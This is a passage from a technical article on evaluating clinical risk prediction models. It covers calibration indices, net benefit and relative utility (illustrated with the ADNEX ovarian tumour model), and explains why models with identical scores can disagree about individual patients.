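| Observed/expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECI (rescaled) | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The ECI fell by 98% while the AUROC stayed the same. A hospital that saw only the AUROC could not have known that the original risks were too low or that a two-number correction could largely fix them.

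The recalibrated figures are too favourable as a forecast for other women, because Van Calster and colleagues estimated a and b from the same 894 women they used to evaluate the result. This method forces the ratio, the intercept and the slope to their ideal values in those women for any model. The ECI of 0.002 is more informative, because adjusting only a and b can't correct every shape of calibration curve. It shows that the original errors were mostly in the level and spread of the predicted risks. Testing the corrected model would require new patients.

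### The integrated calibration index and the expected calibration error

Austin and Steyerberg's integrated calibration index (ICI) starts from the same smooth curve as the ECI but averages the plain distances without squaring them:

ICI = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − oᵢ|

In the three-group example, the ICI is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05. It is easier to interpret than the ECI because it is on the same scale as the risks. The original ADNEX risks were on average 9.4 percentage points from the curve, and the recalibrated risks were on average 1.4 points from it. Because the ICI averages over patients, it gives little weight to ranges of predicted risk with few patients, which are also where the smoother estimates the curve least reliably.

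An average can hide large errors for a few patients, so researchers often report other summaries of the same distances. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* defines E50 as the median distance and E90 as the 90th percentile. Emax is the largest distance. In the RDocumentation example, E50 is 0.059, E90 is 0.083 and Emax is 0.14, so the largest distance is more than twice the median.

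The expected calibration error (ECE), which is common in machine learning, uses groups instead of a curve. It is the average distance between the mean predicted risk and the event rate in each group, weighted by group size. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. Suppose half the patients in a group have a predicted risk of 0.2 and half 0.4, and 30% of each half have the event. The group's mean predicted risk and event rate are both 0.3, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every patient's predicted risk is off by 0.1. An accurate calibration curve would show the error, and the ICI for these patients would be 0.1. In the ADNEX data, where nearly all the errors were in the same direction, the ECE (0.091) and ICI (0.094) were similar.

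*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) includes a newer measure, C\*, that needs neither groups nor a smoother. Researchers order the patients by predicted risk and keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and predicted risks. For a moderately calibrated model, the total stays close to 0, and C\* is based on the total's furthest distance from 0.

### Dependence on the smoother and the sample size

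The observed rate oᵢ in the ECI is an estimate that depends on the smoother and its settings. Chance in the outcomes also shifts the estimated curve above or below its true position. Shifts in either direction add to the ECI because it squares the differences, so even a perfectly calibrated model scores above 0.

Van Calster and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients and scoring a model that gave every patient the exactly correct risk. Its rescaled ECI averaged 0.023, its ICI 0.021 and its ECE 0.033. ADNEX had a lower rescaled ECI after recalibration, 0.002, partly because Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same women on whom they scored it. The ADNEX risks are probably also more spread out than those in the simulation, where the AUROC was only 0.746, and a wider spread lowers the rescaled ECI.

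The same upward bias distorts confidence intervals. For the recalibrated ADNEX model, the ECE was 0.017, but the 95% interval from 1,000 bootstrap samples ran from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. This is probably because resampling adds more random variation to the event rate in each group, which increases the distances. The interval for the ECI, from 0.001 to 0.017, is also lopsided around its estimate of 0.002.

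Calibration curves are least reliable in small validation studies. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues validated a model on only 100 simulated patients, and the calibration curve was unstable even though the model had been built on 10,000 others and its predicted risks were close to correct. They suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, a minimum the ADNEX study meets with 434 and 460. For smaller studies, they consider the intercept and slope safer than a flexible curve, because only two numbers have to be estimated.

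### Why guidance prefers the plot

Van Calster and colleagues list the calibration plot among the few essential items for a validation study, preferably with a smooth curve and a confidence band. They rate the ECI, ICI and ECE as acceptable but not essential, because these indices do not show the nature and direction of the errors. A surgeon would see from the plot that ADNEX risks near 0.10 were too low in these women, but could not tell from an ECI of 0.105 which risks are wrong or whether any of them are near a decision threshold.

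They also advise against replacing the plot with a significance test, such as the once-popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers of events in groups of patients. In a small study, the test can miss serious miscalibration, leading researchers to wrongly report good calibration. In a very large study, it can give a significant result for a trivial error.

There is also no agreed value below which an ECI is good. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* reports that a model with an ECI of 1.67 on the scale from 0 to 100 was still not well calibrated, and concludes that a low ECI is necessary but not sufficient for good calibration. The value looks low largely because of the scale. For a yes-or-no event, it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13, which few doctors would call small.

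A model can have a true ECI of 0 and still not be useful. Van Calster and colleagues call the ECI strictly proper, meaning that on average only the correct probabilities achieve the best value. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* disputes this for the ECE and for its own set of five indices, because a model can get the best score by always predicting the observed frequency. The same objection applies to the raw ECI, which is 0 for a model that gives everyone the prevalence. The rescaled ECI is undefined for that model, but it would be 0 for one that gave each woman the prevalence at her own hospital, provided the hospitals differed. Van Calster and colleagues compared the correct model with ten distorted ones in a simulation, but did not include either of these models. "Strictly proper" is therefore too strong a label, and an ECI should be reported with an AUROC.

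The index is most useful for comparing models on the same patients, with the same smoother and the same scale. Van Hoorde and colleagues did this with the 5,909 women from the ADNEX development data. They randomly split the women into two halves, trained six types of model on one half and compared their calibration on the other. Logistic regression and random forests were the best calibrated, and naive Bayes, a simple method, was the worst. Van Hoorde and colleagues described the ECI as convenient for such comparisons but less informative than the plots. A researcher can look at every plot for six models, but a single number is the only practical way to compare thousands, as in a later experiment that built 59,400 models for ovarian cancer.

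## Relative utility and whether a model improves decisions

Relative utility (RU) shows whether a model helps doctors make better decisions. It compares the decisions the model leads to at a chosen decision threshold with the best policy that needs no model. An RU of 0 means no improvement over that policy, and 1 means perfect prediction. AUROC and the estimated calibration index can't show whether decisions improve because they don't account for the harm done by wrong decisions.

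### Net benefit

Researchers calculate relative utility from net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed for prediction models in 2006. Vickers and Elkin followed an approach to judging predictions that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1884.

Let B again be the benefit of treating a patient who has the event, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. A model that leads to TP true positives and FP false positives among N patients brings a total of TP × B − FP × H. The threshold t fixes H/B at t/(1 − t), so dividing the total by B and by N removes both unknowns:

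net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.10, the net benefit of ADNEX among the 894 women is

414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. In 1,000 women like these, using ADNEX has the same net benefit as giving advanced surgery to 443 women with malignant tumours and to nobody else. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares the calculation to working out the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate before subtracting costs from income, and t/(1 − t) is the exchange rate between unnecessary operations and needed ones.

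The formula has no term for the 20 malignant tumours that ADNEX missed, but they still lower the result because they reduce the number of true positives.

### The default strategy and perfect prediction

Without a model, doctors can treat no one or treat everyone. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone makes every patient with the event a true positive and every other patient a false positive, so its net benefit is

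prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

The net benefit of treating everyone equals 0 when the threshold equals the prevalence. At lower thresholds, treating everyone is better than treating no one, and at higher thresholds, treating no one is better. The better of the two is the default strategy. For the ADNEX women, the prevalence is 0.485, so at a threshold of 0.10 the default is advanced surgery for everyone.

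A model reaches the maximum net benefit, which equals the prevalence, when it selects every patient with the event for treatment and nobody else.

| Policy | Advanced surgery, malignant | Advanced surgery, benign | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Perfect prediction | 434 | 0 | 0.485 |

RU is the share of the distance from the default strategy to perfect prediction that the model covers:

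RU = (net benefit of the model − net benefit of the default) / (prevalence − net benefit of the default)

For ADNEX, the unrounded figures are 0.0144 and 0.0572, which gives an RU of 0.25. The model achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement, despite its AUROC of 0.911.

### A short form that uses the errors directly

When treating everyone is the default, RU reduces to a simpler formula. Write w for t/(1 − t). Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that the model's advantage over treating everyone is

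(w × TN − FN) / N

where TN is the number of true negatives and FN the number of false negatives. The model gains w for each patient it spares an unnecessary treatment and loses 1 for each patient with the event whom it leaves untreated. Perfect prediction has no false negatives and spares everyone without the event, so its advantage is w × (number without the event) / N. Dividing one by the other cancels N, and dividing top and bottom by w gives

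RU = (TN − FN × (1 − t)/t) / number without the event

For ADNEX this is (296 − 20 × 9)/460 = 116/460, or 0.25 again. Each of the 20 missed tumours cancels nine of the 296 spared operations, so the result is worth the same as sparing 116 women an operation (about 13 in every 100 tested) without missing any malignant tumours.

The calculation shows why RU can be low when AUROC is high. Each additional missed tumour lowers the RU of ADNEX by 9/460, or 0.02. If ADNEX had spared the same 296 women but missed 33 tumours instead of 20, it would have been slightly worse than operating on everyone, despite still finding 92% of the malignant tumours.

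RU also depends on prevalence. If ADNEX had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where 20% of the tumours were malignant, its RU at the 0.10 threshold would be 0.54, because there would be fewer malignant tumours to miss and more benign ones to identify correctly.

When the threshold is above the prevalence, treating no one is the default and the formula becomes

RU = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / number with the event

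*Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives both versions in terms of sensitivity and specificity.

Both versions assume that using the model involves no expense or harm for the patient. If a model needs an expensive or invasive test, researchers can subtract a test harm from its net benefit. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of a doctor who would order at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which makes the harm of a scan 1/30, or 0.033. By the same reasoning, the net benefit of ADNEX is 0.0144 higher than that of operating on everyone, so it is worth using only if a doctor would accept about 70 assessments to find one more malignant tumour, which is an easy condition to meet for an ultrasound scan and a blood test.

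### Standardised net benefit

Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence to get standardised net benefit. Its maximum is 1, like that of RU, but it doesn't subtract the net benefit of the default strategy. For ADNEX it is 0.443/0.485, or 0.91, which is only slightly above the 0.88 for operating on everyone.

Confusingly, Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, give "relative utility" as another name for standardised net benefit, which does not subtract the default. In their example, 10% of patients have the event and the threshold is 0.06. The model has a net benefit of 0.055, which they report as 55% of the maximum, while treating everyone achieves 43%. Subtracting the default's net benefit from both the model's and the maximum gives an RU of about 0.2. The two measures agree only when treating no one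 is the default, because the amount to subtract is then 0.

According to Van Calster and colleagues, supporters of standardised net benefit like its fixed maximum, which makes it easier to compare validation studies with different prevalences. Decision scientists object that prevalence is part of a model's clinical value. If one patient in 100 has the event, even a perfect model has a net benefit of only 0.01, and standardising hides how few patients it can help. The same objection applies to RU, so readers also need the net benefit to judge how much a model can help patients.

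### A fixed threshold or the best cut-off

*Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (Baker, Cook and colleagues, 2009) introduced RU in a different form from the one above. Both forms start with a threshold that expresses the ratio of harm to benefit. The calculation above also uses this threshold as the cut-off for the predicted risks, whereas Baker and colleagues use the cut-off on the model's ROC curve that has the highest net benefit at that ratio, whatever predicted risk it corresponds to.

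For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues ran an equivalent search. They gave each missed malignant tumour a weight of 9 and each unnecessary operation a weight of 1, and looked for the cut-off with the lowest average loss per woman. The best cut-off was 0.06, with a loss of 0.35. Operating on everyone gives a loss of 460/894, or 0.515, so the RU at the best cut-off is 1 − 0.35/0.515, or about 0.32, compared with 0.25 at a cut-off of 0.10. The 0.32 is somewhat optimistic, because the cut-off was chosen and scored on the same women.

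Baker's RU can't be negative. The two ends of a ROC curve are treating no one and treating everyone, so the search along the curve can always choose the default strategy. The fixed-threshold RU has no lower limit. If a programming error divides every ADNEX risk by 100, as in the earlier example, the fixed-threshold RU is (460 − 434 × 9)/460, or −7.5. Baker's RU stays at about 0.32, because it depends only on how the model ranks the women by risk.

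Recent work on individual instability uses the fixed-threshold form. Barreñada and colleagues treat an RU of 0 or below as no clinical utility. They report the median RU of their models because a few very low values would distort the mean.

Baker's RU is a good guide to what a model could achieve once its risks are corrected for the local population. A hospital that installs a model as published needs the fixed-threshold RU, because its doctors will compare the uncorrected risks with their own threshold.

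### How miscalibration makes a model harmful

Hoessly gives two conditions that explain when RU is negative. A model beats treating everyone if and only if the event rate among patients below the threshold t is less than t. It beats treating no one if and only if the event rate among the other patients is greater than t. ADNEX meets both conditions at t = 0.10. In that case, 6.3% of the 316 women below the threshold had a malignant tumour, compared with 72% of the other 578.

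Predicted risks that are too low put some patients who need treatment below the treatment threshold, which raises the event rate among patients below it. When predicted risks are too high, patients who don't need treatment get it. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, measured the consequences by simulating 500,000 patients for each of several prevalences and AUROC values and then distorting the correct risks.

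| Distortion | Thresholds at which the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Risks too low | Below the prevalence |
| Risks too high | Above the prevalence |
| Risks too extreme (overfitting) | Both |
| Risks too close to the average | None |

Every distortion reduced net benefit, including the one that never made a model harmful. The loss was smaller when AUROC was higher and when the threshold was close to the prevalence.

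After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove the lymph nodes, which doesn't help if only benign tissue is left. In a real example, Van Calster and Vickers built a model for the probability of benign tissue on 150 such patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53, a sign of heavy overfitting. The model was worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than assuming that none did at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges.

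ADNEX was at risk of the same problem because its predicted risks were too low and the threshold was far below the prevalence. Its strong ranking kept the event rate among women below the threshold low enough to avoid this. Recalibration nearly eliminated its ECI but raised its RU only from 0.25 to about 0.28. The gain was small because about 11% of the women whose predicted risks moved to 0.10 or above had a malignant tumour, just over the rate at which advanced surgery is worthwhile.

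Net benefit depends only on which side of the threshold each patient's predicted risk falls. If the threshold is below 0.11, changing the predicted risk of a woman with a malignant tumour from 0.11 to 0.99 has no effect on RU.

### Decision curves and relative utility curves

Doctors disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually calculate net benefit at many of them. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the threshold, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A relative utility curve plots RU against the threshold.

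Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg use an invented study of 100 men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Using the marker to decide who has a biopsy gives these results:

| Threshold | Net benefit, biopsy for everyone | Net benefit, biopsy if marker positive | RU of the marker |
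|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.194 | −0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.164 | −0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | −0.071 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

The marker helps doctors whose threshold is above about 0.11. A more cautious doctor, who would rather do 20 biopsies than miss one aggressive cancer, does better to ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. RU is highest at a threshold of 0.25, which equals the prevalence. At that threshold, RU equals the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the Youden index gives the marker's value only for a doctor whose threshold matches the prevalence.

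Researchers have to choose a range of thresholds before they interpret the curves. The urologist in the same article sets the lower limit at 5%, partly because the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men, and the upper limit at 20%, because few patients would refuse a biopsy at a higher risk. For ADNEX, clinicians considered thresholds from 0.05 to 0.40 reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues found that the model had a higher net benefit than both reference policies throughout this range, so its RU is positive there.

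Other models fail this test despite some ability to rank patients. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models, one with an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other with an AUROC of 0.61. Neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

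Kerr and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the threshold. The curve usually falls from left to right, so picking its highest point gives a very low threshold. Picking the point where the model is furthest above the other policies tends to give a high one. Neither choice is justified, because the data behind the curve include predicted risks and outcomes but not how much good or harm the treatment does.

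They also point out that a decision curve assumes the same benefit for every patient with the event and the same harm for every patient without it. If older patients tolerate surgery less well, they need a higher threshold and their own decision curve. Reading the whole population's curve at that higher threshold can give the wrong answer, because older patients' predicted risks may be distributed differently.

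A good RU for the whole group can even hide harm in every part of it. In an example from Hoessly, a model gives 50 men and 50 women a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5:

| | Number | Predicted risk | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Men | 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Women | 40 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Women | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The model has moderate calibration, since 80% of the patients with a risk of 0.8 have the event and 20% of those with a risk of 0.2 do. Its RU for all 100 patients is 0.6. But it treats ten men who should not be treated and leaves ten women untreated who should be treated. The default is to treat none of the men and all of the women. The model's RU is −0.25 in each group, so a doctor who followed these defaults would do better than the model.

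### The dispute over confidence intervals

The RU of 0.25 for ADNEX depends heavily on the count of 20 missed tumours, which might have been 14 or 27 in another sample of women. A rough calculation from the four counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.43, and about nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the missed tumours. The interval for the model's AUROC, 0.894 to 0.927, is far narrower.

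Statisticians disagree about whether to report such intervals for net benefit. The inventors of decision curves once favoured them, and *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) showed how to calculate them. In a 2019 editorial, Kerr, Marsh and Janes recommended that researchers report the uncertainty because policy makers need to know about it. They considered intervals especially important where doctors currently treat no one.

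Vickers and colleagues argue the opposite in a 2023 article. They imagine a statistician choosing between two buses to the station. Past data suggest a 70% chance of catching the train with one and 67% with the other, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician has to take one, and should take the one with the better odds. A doctor with a patient also has to decide, and should use the policy with the highest net benefit, however small or uncertain its lead.

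Vickers and colleagues then show what would happen if a model had to improve net benefit by a statistically significant amount before it could be used. In a simulated validation study of 600 men who have had a biopsy, a well-calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.76. At a threshold of 0.10, its net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for a biopsy for everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no loss in cancers found, but its 95% interval just includes 0. To have a reasonable chance of a significant result, the study would need four or five times as many men at a threshold of 0.10 and about 12,000 men at 0.075. At 0.05, even 250,000 would be too few. They conclude that requiring significance would keep useful models out of clinics.

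Their argument is strong against significance tests but weaker against showing the interval. They accept that uncertainty should guide further research, and they would call for more data when the lower end of an interval shows a clear possibility of harm. Kerr and her co-authors want the interval for much the same reason. The remaining dispute is whether readers would treat an interval that includes 0 as proof that a model doesn't work, which is a real danger in a field used to p-values.

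The bus example also assumes that switching is free. Vickers and colleagues argue that the size of the lead doesn't matter because a decision analysis already includes every harm and cost, but a typical decision curve leaves out the cost of installing a model, training staff and changing established practice. A hospital that must pay those costs has good reason to ask how likely the gain is to be close to 0.

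Researchers still disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for measures of clinical utility. In a 2024 overview, Van Calster and colleagues, including Vickers and Kerr, recommend confidence intervals for performance measures in general but exempt measures of clinical utility, citing the recent debate. Hoessly, however, advises researchers to add confidence bands to decision curves.

Vickers and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that the model is the best of the available policies. For ADNEX at a risk threshold of 0.10, the same rough calculation gives a probability of about 99%. That figure accounts only for chance variation in which women joined the study. Researchers with data from many hospitals can instead estimate the probability that the model would be the best policy at a new hospital. That estimate is more useful to a hospital outside the study than a narrow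 interval calculated for other hospitals.

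## Why two models can share all three scores and disagree about a patient

Researchers calculate AUROC, the ECI and relative utility from two values for each patient, the predicted risk and whether the event occurred. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, the ECI only on the average outcome at each level of risk, and relative utility only on the counts on each side of the decision threshold. None of them uses a patient's identity, so two models can have the same scores while giving individual patients very different risks.

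The ADNEX data show how much could change. Take the predicted risks of the 434 women with malignant tumours, shuffle them, and deal them out again among the same 434 women. Then do the same for the 460 women with benign tumours. The list still contains the same pairs of risk and outcome, so AUROC is still 0.911, RU is still 0.25 and the ECI doesn't change either. But on average about 250 of the 894 women would have moved to the other side of the 0.10 threshold. (The expected number is 2 × 414 × 20/434, or 38, among the women with malignant tumours, and 2 × 164 × 296/460, or 211, among the others.)

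Nobody could build a model that shuffles risks in this way, because it would need each woman's diagnosis in advance. But ordinary models can also have identical scores and still disagree about half of all patients.

### Two models with equal scores and opposite advice

Suppose that doctors can use a blood test and a scan to predict an event. Each is positive in half of all patients, and the result of one is independent of the result of the other. The event rate is 0.02 if both are negative, 0.10 if one is positive and 0.30 if both are. Model A uses only the blood test and model B uses only the scan. In a typical group of 400 patients, the numbers are:

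| Blood test | Scan | Patients | Patients with the event | Event rate | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Positive | Negative | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Negative | Positive | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Positive | Positive | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A can't separate patients by their scans. Of the 200 patients with a positive blood test, 10 + 30 = 40 have the event, so it predicts 0.20 for all of them. Of the 200 with a negative blood test, 12 have the event, so it predicts 0.06.

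Its three scores follow from these counts:

- **ECI.** The observed rate is 40/200 = 0.20 where the model predicts 0.20, and 12/200 = 0.06 where it predicts 0.06. The model has perfect moderate calibration and an ECI of 0.
- **AUROC.** The 52 patients with the event and the 348 without it form 18,096 pairs. The model ranks 40 × 188 = 7,520 of them correctly and ties 40 × 160 + 12 × 188 = 8,656. With ties counted as half, AUROC is (7,520 + 4,328)/18,096, or 0.65.
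- **RU at a threshold of 0.10.** The prevalence is 0.13, so the default is to treat everyone. The model spares 188 patients an unnecessary treatment and misses 12 with the event, which gives (188 − 12 × 9)/348, or 0.23.

Model B uses the scan instead of the blood test, and its counts are the same as model A's, so all three scores are the same. Yet the two models lead to opposite decisions for the 200 patients with exactly one positive result. For a patient with a positive blood test and a negative scan, model A predicts a risk of 0.20, which favors treatment, while model B predicts 0.06, which doesn't.

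The two models' scores are equal even at thresholds where wrong advice leaves the disputed patients worse off on average. At a threshold of 0.10 it doesn't, because the event rate among these patients is also exactly 0.10, so treatment does them as much good as harm on average. At a threshold of 0.15, both models have an RU of 0.23, and each recommends treatment for 100 patients whose event rate of 0.10 is too low to justify it. A model that used both tests would have an RU of 0.34. At a threshold of 0.07, both models have an RU of 0.08, against 0.21 for a model with both tests, because each leaves untreated 100 patients who should have treatment.

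Lemeshow, Klar and Teres (1995), in *Outcome prediction for individual intensive care patients*, compared alternative models that estimate an intensive care patient's probability of dying in hospital. The models agreed well about patients as a group but differed considerably for individual patients. Lemeshow and colleagues therefore urged great caution in using such models to pick out patients who are unlikely to benefit from intensive care.

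### The reference class problem

Neither model in the example is wrong about the patient with a positive blood test and a negative scan, because each gives the event rate in its own group of patients. That rate is 0.20 among all patients with a positive blood test and 0.06 among all patients with a negative scan.

This is the reference class problem, which predates clinical prediction models. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces it to John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single future event, "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class", and that different classes result in different probabilities.

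Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics examination. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of all his examinations that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable, but they usually differ, and neither uses everything a teacher with the full records would know about Karl's ability and the difficulty of the examination.

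Using the narrowest possible group doesn't solve the problem. Dawid gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying within 12 months. The insurer can look up people of Sam's age and sex, then only those who also smoke as he does, then only those who also exercise as much. Each added detail leaves fewer people, until only Sam is left, and he hasn't yet lived through the 12 months. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at a stable value along the way. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its probability would then be 0 or 1.

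Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the difficulty affects every theory of probability that can guide decisions, although some philosophers hoped a different definition would remove it.

Although there is no single correct group, the risks from different groups are related. Dawid shows that if one set of well-calibrated forecasts uses more information than another, the more detailed risks average out to the less detailed ones. In the example, patients with a risk of 0.20 from model A have event rates of 0.10 or 0.30 once their scans are known, which average to 0.20. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available.

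He also explains that if two forecasters use the same information and are both calibrated in every group it can define, their forecasts must become practically identical as the number of cases grows. Two models that disagree because they use different predictors can therefore both be right about their own groups, but if two models use the same predictors and persistently disagree, at least one has the wrong rates. This result doesn't determine any one patient's risk, because changing a limited number of forecasts doesn't affect calibration in the long run. No general method guarantees calibration in every such group.

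Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much the problem matters. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that it isn't really a problem, because researchers can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of cases that interest them. Hu, writing about the fairness of risk scores, is more pessimistic because an imperfect model can't be calibrated in every group. Someone could always define a group made up only of people the model gets wrong. For example, Model A is calibrated among patients with a positive blood test and among those with a negative one, but among patients with a positive scan, the event rate is 0.10 where the model predicts 0.06 and 0.30 where it predicts 0.20.

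The optimistic view holds for a hospital that can list the groups it cares about and has enough patients in each. It is less useful for a single patient, because a doctor still has to decide which of that patient's groups should count.

### Testing models on the patients they disagree about

A doctor who sees risks of 0.20 and 0.06 for the same patient can do more than pick one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can know an individual's probability, but show that two models with large disagreements can't both survive a comparison with enough data. Their method has four steps:

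1. Find a large group of patients for whom one model predicts clearly higher risks than the other.
2. Measure the event rate in that group. Since the models predict different averages, at least one of them must be wrong.
3. Shift the wrong model's predictions for the group so that their average matches the measured rate.
4. Repeat until the models agree about almost everyone.

The process ends after a limited number of rounds because each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below 0.

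In the two-test example, the patients with a positive blood test and a negative scan form one such group. Their event rate of 0.10 differs from both models' predictions. After both models are corrected for this group and for the patients with the opposite results, they predict 0.10 for everyone with exactly one positive test and agree about all 400 patients.

Both models are still wrong about half of the patients. They predict 0.20 for patients with two positive tests, whose event rate is 0.30, and 0.06 for patients with no positive tests, whose event rate is 0.02. The procedure never checked these predictions because the models already agreed on them. Roth and colleagues state that their method guarantees agreement between the models but does not guarantee that their predictions are correct.

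The corrections also raise AUROC from 0.65 to 0.73, because the corrected models rank patients as a model with both tests would. RU at the 0.10 threshold stays at 0.23. The raw ECI unexpectedly gets worse, from 0 to 0.0029, even though no patient's predicted risk has moved further from the event rate for their test results. A developer who chose between the original and corrected versions by ECI alone would choose the less accurate risks.

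Reconciling two models also takes many patients from the group they disagree about. When the event rate is about 0.10, a sample of 100 such patients estimates it with a standard error of 0.03, which is enough to reject a prediction of 0.20. If one model predicts 0.08 and the other 0.12, telling them apart takes about 900 such patients. Many clinical models are trained on far fewer patients in total.

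Roth and colleagues acknowledge that predictions for some people will remain in dispute, and they imagine one such person, Kasey. They can't tell Kasey which prediction is right. They can promise only that few people are in the same position, so a panel of experts could spend extra time on each case.

### How random error affects group scores

Models with the same predictors can disagree too, partly because of random error from the samples of patients used to train them. This error affects group scores only slightly.

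The Brier score shows this most directly. It is the average squared gap between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Write r for the event rate among patients with the same predictor values, and suppose that the model predicts p = r + e, where e is a random error that averages 0. Then

average of (p − y)² = average of (r − y)² + average of e²

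Expanding the square also gives a term 2e(r − y), but it averages 0 in new patients because errors that arose from the training data are unrelated to the new patients' outcomes. The error therefore adds only its variance to the Brier score.

An error in predicted risk with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score. Van Calster and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.133 for ADNEX, so an error of this size would raise such a score by only 2%. But if the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of such models would give a woman whose event rate is 0.12 a risk between 0.02 and 0.22, and about a third would put her below the 0.10 threshold. Two such models have the same expected Brier score, even though their risks for the same patient typically differ by about 0.07.

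The same equation holds when the gap between p and r comes from a missing predictor. Models A and B both have a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.102 for a model that uses both tests. The Brier score therefore reflects the difference between moderate and strong calibration, which the ECI does not, but a reader would hardly guess from a gap of 0.006 that half the patients have a risk that is off by 0.10.

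Random error also flattens the calibration curve in new data, as in any overfitted model, because the patients with the highest predicted risks include many whose predictions are too high by chance. If V is the variance of the event rates across patients and σ is the standard deviation of the error, a straight line fitted to the calibration plot has a slope of about V/(V + σ²), where 1 is ideal.

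For a calibrated model, V equals prevalence × (1 − prevalence) minus the Brier score. With the ADNEX figures, this gives about 0.117, and errors of different sizes would then have roughly these effects:

| Standard deviation of the error | Width of the range that holds 95% of a patient's predicted risks | Increase in Brier score | Slope of the calibration plot | Rescaled ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
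| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.0100 | 0.92 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.0225 | 0.84 | 0.026 |

Even in the last row, the rescaled ECI is only a quarter of the 0.105 that ADNEX had before recalibration. Detecting a slope of 0.98 is also unrealistic, because the confidence interval for the ADNEX calibration slope ran from 0.83 to 1.05 with 894 women. That slope uses log-odds, so it isn't exactly comparable.

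The flattening is easier to see when the event rates are closer together. If V were 0.01, as it might be for a rarer event, an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 would reduce the slope to 0.80. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) therefore warn that models with very unstable individual risks are more likely to be miscalibrated in the patients they are meant for.

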